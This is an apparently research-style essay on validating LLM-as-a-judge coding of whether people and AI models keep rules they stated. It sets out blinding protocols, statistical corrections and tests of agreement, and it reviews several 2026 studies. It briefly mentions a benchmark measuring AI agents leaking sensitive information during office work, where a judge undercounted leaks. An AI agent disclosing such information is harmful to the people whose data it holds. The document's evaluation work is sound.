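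Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether a rule's text can settle what it covers. Followers of H. L. A. Hart hold that it sometimes can, while followers of Lon Fuller hold that nobody can understand a rule without considering its purpose. Fuller's example is a truck that stands as a memorial in a park where vehicles are banned. The truck is a vehicle, but it endangers no one. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) tested the question experimentally in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*. Nunes and colleagues tested 115 people on cases like Fuller's and found that they gave weight to both text and purpose.

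*Moral appraisals guide intuitive legal determinations* reports that, across six studies with 2,541 participants, verdicts on whether someone had broken a rule depended partly on the person's "extraneous blameworthiness", meaning blame for something other than the conduct at issue. The verdicts also depended on how participants judged the rule's purpose and on what the person knew. Participants departed from the rule's wording more often under time pressure and less often when they had to wait before answering.

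This is the nearest human evidence for a condemning reading, but it is limited in two ways. The studies recorded only verdicts, so a participant who disliked the actor may have reached a harsher verdict without reading the rule differently. Participants also blamed the actor for something outside the rule, whereas a coder of stated rules would be reacting to the actions the rule covers. The effect of time pressure still matters in practice because coders often work quickly through hundreds of transcripts. Slowing them down should make their readings follow the rule's wording more closely, though it wouldn't settle a cutoff for "clearly worse".

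In *Judge AI*, the sympathetic portrayal affected professional judges but not GPT, so language models may be less swayed by this influence than humans in some settings.

### Language models compared with trained raters

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared language-model judges with people on two errors that educational researchers have studied for decades. Severity is a rater's general tendency to give low scores. Halo occurs when one overall impression affects scores that should be separate, as when a teacher who likes an essay's argument also marks its grammar too generously. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese essays written for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them scored 1,400 English essays that two trained people had also scored.

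On the Brazilian essays, the average scores of the most lenient and the most severe model differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000. All twelve models correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so correlations alone would not have revealed the difference. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. A range across eleven raters will be wider than a gap between two. Sunkavalli allowed for this by comparing standard deviations, and the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human pair.

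Every model also scored all four sets of English essays more harshly on average than the two people did, so averaging the models' scores would not have removed the difference. But the two people were trained raters, while the models had only a short written guide. People who code stated rules without first training together might differ from one another much more than these two did.

Sunkavalli found that models showed less halo than trained people when both scored the same English essays on the same traits. Halo was measured by removing the part of each score explained by the essay's overall quality and the rater's severity, then calculating how strongly the remaining parts of a rater's separate scores correlated. A comparison using different essays and rubrics had misleadingly suggested the opposite, because the models averaged 0.26 on the Brazilian essays and the people averaged 0.15 on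 the English ones.

| English essays | Models, median (range) | The two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The people's halo on set 7 had been between 0.00 and 0.07 in the first analysis. The second analysis used the same human scores but estimated each essay's quality from the models and the people together. With eleven models and two people, that estimate mostly reflects the models' scores. If a person liked an essay more than the models' scores would predict, all of that person's scores for it would be higher than expected, and the calculation would count this as halo. The reversed result may therefore overstate human halo, and the first may have understated it. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that the second comparison was not part of the preregistered plan.

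Halo could also affect the coding of rules. A judge or person who sees a shopper make one extravagant purchase may form a bad impression that influences their verdicts on the other nine purchases or their reading of the rule. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score each trait in a separate call, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, although one model didn't improve.

The models differed in severity far more than two trained people did, but there is no good evidence that models show a stronger halo effect. Neither finding shows whether models or people are more prone to contamination. Given the human evidence, unblinded human codes can't be treated as the truth. If a model judge disagrees with them, the human coders may be the ones who let the transcript change their reading of the rule.

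### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they compare a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clear one. An examiner who looks at the suspect's print first may start to see its features in the smudge. A procedure called linear sequential unmasking has the examiner analyze the smudged print and record its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may revise this analysis afterward, but has to log each change.

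For stated rules, the rule is the smudge and the transcript is the suspect's print. A coder would work in this order:

1. The coder reads the shopper's rule and the ten product pairs, without the purchases, and writes down a cutoff for "clearly worse" and how confident they are in it.
2. The researcher stores this reading with the date.
3. The coder sees the purchases and marks the violations.
4. If the coder now wants to change the reading, they record the new version and the reason, and the original stays on file.

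Suppose the coder first wrote "a full star" and changed it to "half a star" after seeing what the shopper bought. The count falls from 3 violations to 2, and the researcher can report both numbers. Some changes are legitimate, such as when the transcript identifies the file that an agent's rule mentions. The log lets a second person distinguish that kind of change from one made only because the shopper would otherwise have broken the rule.

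Researchers can also use the log to measure contamination. If coders revise their readings about equally often in the subject's favor and against it, the revisions may be ordinary second thoughts. If nearly all the revisions made after transcripts that show a violation excuse the subject, the transcripts are probably causing the revisions. Coders who know that someone will read the log may revise less, so the log would tend to underestimate the effect in ordinary coding.

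A crime-scene examiner usually has one ambiguous item, but in a study of stated rules, both the rule and the transcript may be ambiguous. As with split calls, whoever records what happened shouldn't see the rule. Coders also remember earlier subjects, so one shopper's purchases could affect how they read the next shopper's rule. To prevent this, they should write down their readings of all the rules before they open any transcript. A language model doesn't have this problem if each request starts afresh.

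The same precautions suit psychologists who code people's accounts of how they solved a task. One coder can classify the accounts with names and scores removed, while another scores the performance without reading the accounts. Trials of psychological treatments already use blinding widely. In *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a review of 52 trials, all 18 that relied on an assessor's ratings reported that the assessors were blind to the treatment. Five of the 18 didn't explain how they kept the assessors blind, so readers can't tell whether the blinding worked. The equivalent detail in a study of stated rules is what each coder had seen when they recorded their interpretation.

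## How should a judge be validated against blinded human coders?

Human coders who see the transcript while interpreting the rule may make the same error as the judge, and a shared error raises agreement.

Suppose 100 shoppers state the rule "I choose the cheaper item unless it is clearly worse", and each pays more once when the cheaper item's rating is 0.7 stars lower. Two coders who see only the rule and that purchase can't tell whether 0.7 stars is enough, so each flags half of the purchases at random as violations. They agree 50% of the time, and Cohen's kappa is 0. Now suppose both coders read the full transcripts. Half of the shoppers otherwise kept their rule, and each coder flags the 0.7-star purchase for 10% of them. The other half broke it repeatedly, and each coder flags the purchase for 90% of them. The coders now agree on 82% of the purchases ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), and kappa is 0.64.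 Agreement rose only because both coders reacted the same way to the shoppers' other purchases, so if one of them is the judge, it appears to pass validation even though the two have no common understanding of "clearly worse".

### Three groups of coders

To detect contamination, a researcher needs human coders who have seen different things. The researcher assigns the coders at random to three groups:

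1. Interpreters receive each stated rule and a description of the situations, but no transcript. They write down a reading with definite cutoffs.
2. Appliers receive that fixed reading and the actions, and mark the violations. They don't know who the subject was, or whether it was a person or an AI model.
3. Joint coders receive the rule and the transcript together and mark the violations, as in ordinary coding. They don't know the subject's identity either, because otherwise the comparison with the other groups would mix two effects.

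The judge codes the same subjects twice, once in a joint call and once in split calls. In the table, "blinded codes" are those the interpreters and appliers produce between them.

| Comparison | What a difference reveals |
|---|---|
| Joint call and split calls | The effect on the judge of seeing the transcript while interpreting, plus any other effect of splitting the task |
| Joint coders and blinded codes | The same effect in people |
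| Split calls and blinded codes | The judge's ordinary errors, such as missed facts, misread rules and constant strictness |
| Joint call and blinded codes | Ordinary errors and contamination combined |
| Joint call and joint coders | Errors that the judge and the people don't share |
| Split calls and joint coders | The judge's ordinary errors mixed with the people's contamination |

Most validations make only the fifth comparison. Shared contamination would produce high agreement in that comparison, but lower agreement between the joint call and the blinded codes. Agreement with the blinded codes would then rise again when the judge uses split calls.

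The second comparison is flawed because blinded coding splits the work between two people, one who writes down a reading of the rule and one who applies it, while a joint coder does both alone. To remove this difference, the joint coders can also write down their readings for the appliers to use. The two sets of codes then differ only in what the interpreters had seen. A shift between them still counts as contamination only if it depends on the subject's conduct, which the transcript-swap test can establish.

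Deleting the subject's name isn't enough to hide its group, because AI models often have a recognizable style. A neutral record such as "bought the more expensive item, rating gap 0.5" helps hide that style. The researcher can also ask the appliers to guess whether each subject was a person or a model, and check whether they do better than chance.

### When the judge's errors depend on the group

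The blinded codes make it possible to calculate two properties of the judge. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true violations that the judge flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of compliant actions that it passes. With $\pi$ as the true violation rate, the earlier formula for a judge's observed rate becomes

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{Se}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

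$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates Se and Sp from a calibration set, a sample of items with trusted labels. A comparison of groups depends on whether they share one calibration set or each have their own. In this invented case, people and AI models break their rules equally often, but the judge misses more of the people's violations, perhaps because it interprets their looser wording leniently.

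| | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Observed rate | 30.5% | 22.4% |
| Corrected with the group's own values | 30% | 30% |
| Corrected with averaged values (0.80 and 0.965) | 35.3% | 24.7% |

For people, the observed rate is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.224. The judge creates a gap of 8.1 points where none exists, and correcting with the averaged values widens it to 10.6. A shared correction always widens the gap because it subtracts the same amount from both rates and then divides both by Se + Sp − 1. Here that divisor is 0.765, so any gap grows by a factor of about 1.31.

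Youden's *J* (Se + Sp − 1) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it for two judges that graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, while Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. On math questions, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. For biology, using a shared correction could give a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive.

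Fiedler recommends checking whether *J* differs between the groups, and warns that finding no difference isn't enough to justify a shared correction. A judge with Se 0.90 and Sp 0.80 for one group and the reverse for the other has a *J* of 0.70 for both. If the true rate were 30% in both groups, the measured rate would be 41% for the first and 31% for the second. So the researcher should compare Se and Sp separately across groups.

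A correction also depends on the accuracy of the human codes it uses. Suppose the human coders had seen the people's transcripts and excused exactly the violations that the judge missed. The judge's sensitivity would appear to be 1 and its specificity about 0.98, and the corrected violation rate for people would be 21% instead of the true 30%.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that Se and Sp are the same in the human-coded sample as in the rest of the data. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this assumption. It starts from the human codes and uses the judge only to adjust for the luck of the sample. Fiedler gives the formula for a refined version, PPI++:

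$$\hat\pi = \bar{Y}_{\text{coded}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{coded}}).$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{coded}}$ is the human coders' violation rate in the sample, $\hat{p}_{\text{coded}}$ is the judge's rate in the same sample, and $\hat{p}_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's rate in the rest of the data. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the original method, while PPI++ sets it to reduce the variance.

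Suppose blinded coders find violations in 32% of a sample of people's actions. The judge flags 24.5% of that sample but only 22.4% of the remaining actions, so violations are probably slightly more common in the sample than in the rest. With $\lambda$ = 1, the estimate is 32 + (22.4 − 24.5) = 29.9%. The judge's leniency cancels out because it affects both of its rates. If the judge were useless, $\lambda$ would be close to 0 and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human codes.

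PPI++ needs a separate human-coded sample for each group, and each sample must be representative of its group, or the researcher must know how to reweight it. In Fiedler's simulations, the confidence intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference about as often as they should, even with a poor judge, whereas those from a shared Rogan–Gladen correction often missed it. But PPI++ also treats the human codes as the truth, so it would reproduce any contamination in them.

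### Choosing which actions to code

A random sample of actions from each group is the simplest choice, but it may contain few violations. With 100 coded actions and a true violation rate of 30%, there would be only about 30 violations from which to estimate sensitivity. A sensitivity estimate of 0.70 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.54 to 0.86, which is barely narrow enough to distinguish the two groups in the invented case.

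Rarer violations make the problem worse. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had judges evaluate the same chatbot answers in six languages. One judge, Command-A, gave matching verdicts across languages 99.89% of the time on whether an answer to a request for advice was a refusal, yet Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00. Almost none of the answers were refusals, so the data couldn't show whether the judge would recognize one consistently.

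A researcher can find more violations by coding extra actions that the judge flagged, but must then reweight the results. Suppose the judge flags 224 of 1,000 of the people's actions, and blinded coders check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. They would find about 94 violations among the flagged actions and 12 among the unflagged. Dividing 94 by the total of 106 gives a sensitivity of 0.89, far above the true 0.70. Each coded flagged action represents 2.24 actions and each coded unflagged one represents 7.76, so weighting the violations by these numbers brings the estimate back to about 0.70.

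Actions by the same subject also aren't independent, because a single misread rule can produce ten wrong codes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, handles a similar problem well. It estimated a classifier's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94) from human labels and used them to correct the results for 65,704 pairs of review items. It computed confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, redrawing the sensitivity and specificity each time. A study of stated rules would resample whole subjects. The correction assumes constant error rates across all the pairs, a limitation stated in the paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also provides a method for allocating the human coding to shorten the confidence interval.

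### The direction of disagreements

Overall agreement doesn't show whether the judge's errors mostly excuse subjects or mostly condemn them. McNemar's test does, by using only the actions on which two coders disagree. If $b$ is the number that only the human flagged and $c$ the number that only the judge flagged, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

If the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, and a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 coded actions per group in the invented case, the judge misses 30 of the models' violations and wrongly flags 35 of their compliant actions. The statistic is 0.4, which gives no sign of a lean. For people, the judge misses 90 violations and wrongly flags 14 compliant actions, and the statistic is 55.5. Pooling the groups would make the judge look lenient in general and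 hide that it is lenient only toward people.

The test can also compare the judge's joint call with its split calls on the same actions. If the split calls find more violations than the joint call, that would suggest that seeing the transcript makes the judge more charitable. Equal counts wouldn't rule out contamination, because the judge may excuse some subjects and condemn others.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether AI agents leak sensitive information while doing office work. A GPT-5.2 judge decides whether an agent's message disclosed each sensitive item. In 38 of the judge's 43 disagreements with human annotators, the humans saw a disclosure and the judge didn't. Fu and colleagues conclude that their leakage rates are lower bounds.

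McNemar's test would give a statistic of 25.3 for the 38-to-5 split, but the 43 disagreements are probably not independent. The three annotators disagreed with the judge on 9%, 17% and 17% of items, which adds up to exactly 43 disagreements if there were 100 items, so the same item may be counted up to three times. The judge matched the annotators' majority verdict 88% of the time, which would leave 12 disagreements. An exact version of the test gives p = 0.006 if those split 11 to 1, and p = 0.04 if they split 10 to 2. The lean is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than 43 independent disagreements would provide.

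### Rules on which blinded coders disagree

Blinded interpreters won't always agree. Suppose three of five write that "clearly worse" means a full star and two write half a star. The purchase with a gap of half a star is then a violation only under the majority reading. A validation that treats the majority as the truth would count a judge's pass as an error, although two of the five interpreters would also have passed it.

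*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items that have more than one correct rating. It reports that common validation methods can select a judge that performs 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several correct ratings. It also emphasizes that how researchers ask for ratings affects the result. For stated rules, the interpreters could list every cutoff they would accept as well as the one they prefer. The judge's verdict would then count as an error only if it conflicts with all the accepted cutoffs.

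This standard is fairer to the judge, but it can hide contamination. Suppose the judge passes the half-star purchase for 80% of people and 40% of AI models. None of these verdicts counts as an error, yet the judge is applying different cutoffs to the two groups. Dropping disputed rules from the study would be worse, because a judge can most easily adjust its interpretation of a rule when the wording supports several readings.

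The researcher can estimate sensitivity and specificity from the actions on which all accepted readings agree. For the disputed actions, the researcher can measure how often the judge changes its verdict between split and joint calls, separately for each group. The researcher should report the violation rate with a range that covers the accepted readings.

### Can the judge replace a human coder?

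Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test of whether a researcher may use a model instead of hiring another person. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks who agrees better with those who remain, the judge or the person left out. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the person if the data show that

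$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of a model. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple testing.

A judge can pass and still distort a comparison between groups. Suppose expert blinded coders always agree with one another. The judge in the invented case matches them on 93.5% of the models' actions and 89.6% of the people's, so $\rho^h$ exceeds $\rho^f$ by 0.065 for the models and 0.104 for the people. Both differences are well below 0.2, and with 100 actions from each group, the judge would be expected to pass for both. It would still report a gap of 8.1 points between the groups, even though they behave identically.

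*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test, by some of the same researchers, that is stricter in this situation. It replaces one human code per item with the judge's code and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If the humans never disagree, the judge may not add any disagreement, so the judge in the invented case would fail. The test also works when different annotators code different items, as often happens in large projects. Across 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed with a standard step-by-step prompt.

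The allowance grows as human agreement falls, so a judge can pass too easily when people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha dropped below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also show that pooling annotators can hide failures within particular groups. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed with all annotators pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. A study of stated rules would likewise need to run the test separately for subjects who are people and subjects that are AI models.

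A judge does better on both tests the more it agrees with the human annotators, whether or not they are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the optimal judge always gives the annotators' majority verdict. If that verdict is contaminated, the optimal judge's is too, and a judge that reads the rule without the transcript could fail because it doesn't make the annotators' mistake. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. For stated rules, the annotators in either test should therefore be blinded coders.

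### Three validations from 2026

Recent studies do hide information from their coders, though mostly to prevent other biases. CI-Work is one example. In a second, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with chatbots that the researchers had oversold, undersold or described accurately, and GPT-5 scored what they produced. In a third, *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) tested a prompt that lists what an AI assistant doesn't know about its user, and GPT-5.2 scored the assistant's advice.

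| Validation | What the researchers hid | Agreement between judge and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Morabito and colleagues | From human raters: the chatbot, how the researchers had described it, and the judge's scores | Rank correlation of 0.301 |
| Fu and colleagues | From annotators: the benchmark's own label for each item | 83% to 91% on whether the agent disclosed an item |
| Litvak and Liu | From the judge: which prompt the assistant had received | 194 of 200 choices between two responses |

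Morabito and colleagues conclude that their judge agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.298). The human figure compares single raters with each other, but the judge's figure compares the judge with the average of three raters, which is less noisy and therefore easier to match. A fourth rater similar to the other three would be expected to correlate with their average at about 0.41. By the same calculation, the judge did better than a fourth rater on matching a target image (0.575 against about 0.50), but much worse on job-application messages (0.171 against 0.39) and funny acronyms (0.156 against 0.32). For the messages, the judge also saw the job description and the participants' instructions, while the human raters saw only the message.

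The judge's correlation with the raters was 0.483 for work produced with Claude models and 0.179 for work produced with GPT models. This difference could reflect group-dependent error, which distorts comparisons. But the reported p-values imply only about 27 submissions per model family, so the difference may be due to chance.

A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified participants' messages as collaborative or directive and agreed only modestly with the human consensus (kappa = 0.269). Its errors could have created differences between the groups, although Morabito and colleagues argue that they couldn't because the classifier had no information about what participants had been told about their chatbot. In one task, oversold participants wrote shorter messages than undersold ones, so a classifier that is less accurate on short messages would make more errors on the oversold group, even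 without group labels. A judge of stated rules can likewise treat people and AI models differently without labels because they write differently.

The 97% agreement in Litvak and Liu's study comes from two people who each compared 50 pairs of responses on two traits. They chose the response that showed the trait more strongly, and the researchers checked whether the judge had given it the higher score. This tests whether the judge ranks responses correctly, but a judge that scored every response a point too high would reach the same agreement. The human comparisons also left out harmful advice and sycophancy, the scores most similar to violation codes. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was consistently stricter on those two scores.

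Hiding the prompt from the judge may not have worked completely either. The judge is instructed not to count structural labels such as "STAKES:", a heading in the prompt under test. If some responses repeated these headings, the judge could have identified the prompt that produced them.

None of the three validations could have measured contamination, because none compared coders who interpreted the standard before seeing the behavior with coders who saw both together. They also used the researchers' criteria or general privacy norms instead of rules the subjects had stated. CI-Work comes closest to the blinded protocol. Its annotators first decided whether each item was appropriate to share, then compared the items with the agent's message. The benchmark had also labeled each item as sensitive or essential before any agent acted, so its judge only had to decide whether the agent disclosed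 the item. To test for contamination, Fu and colleagues could show a second group of annotators the agent's message before asking which items were appropriate to share. If this group approved more of the disclosed items than the first group did, the agent's behavior would have changed how they understood the norm.
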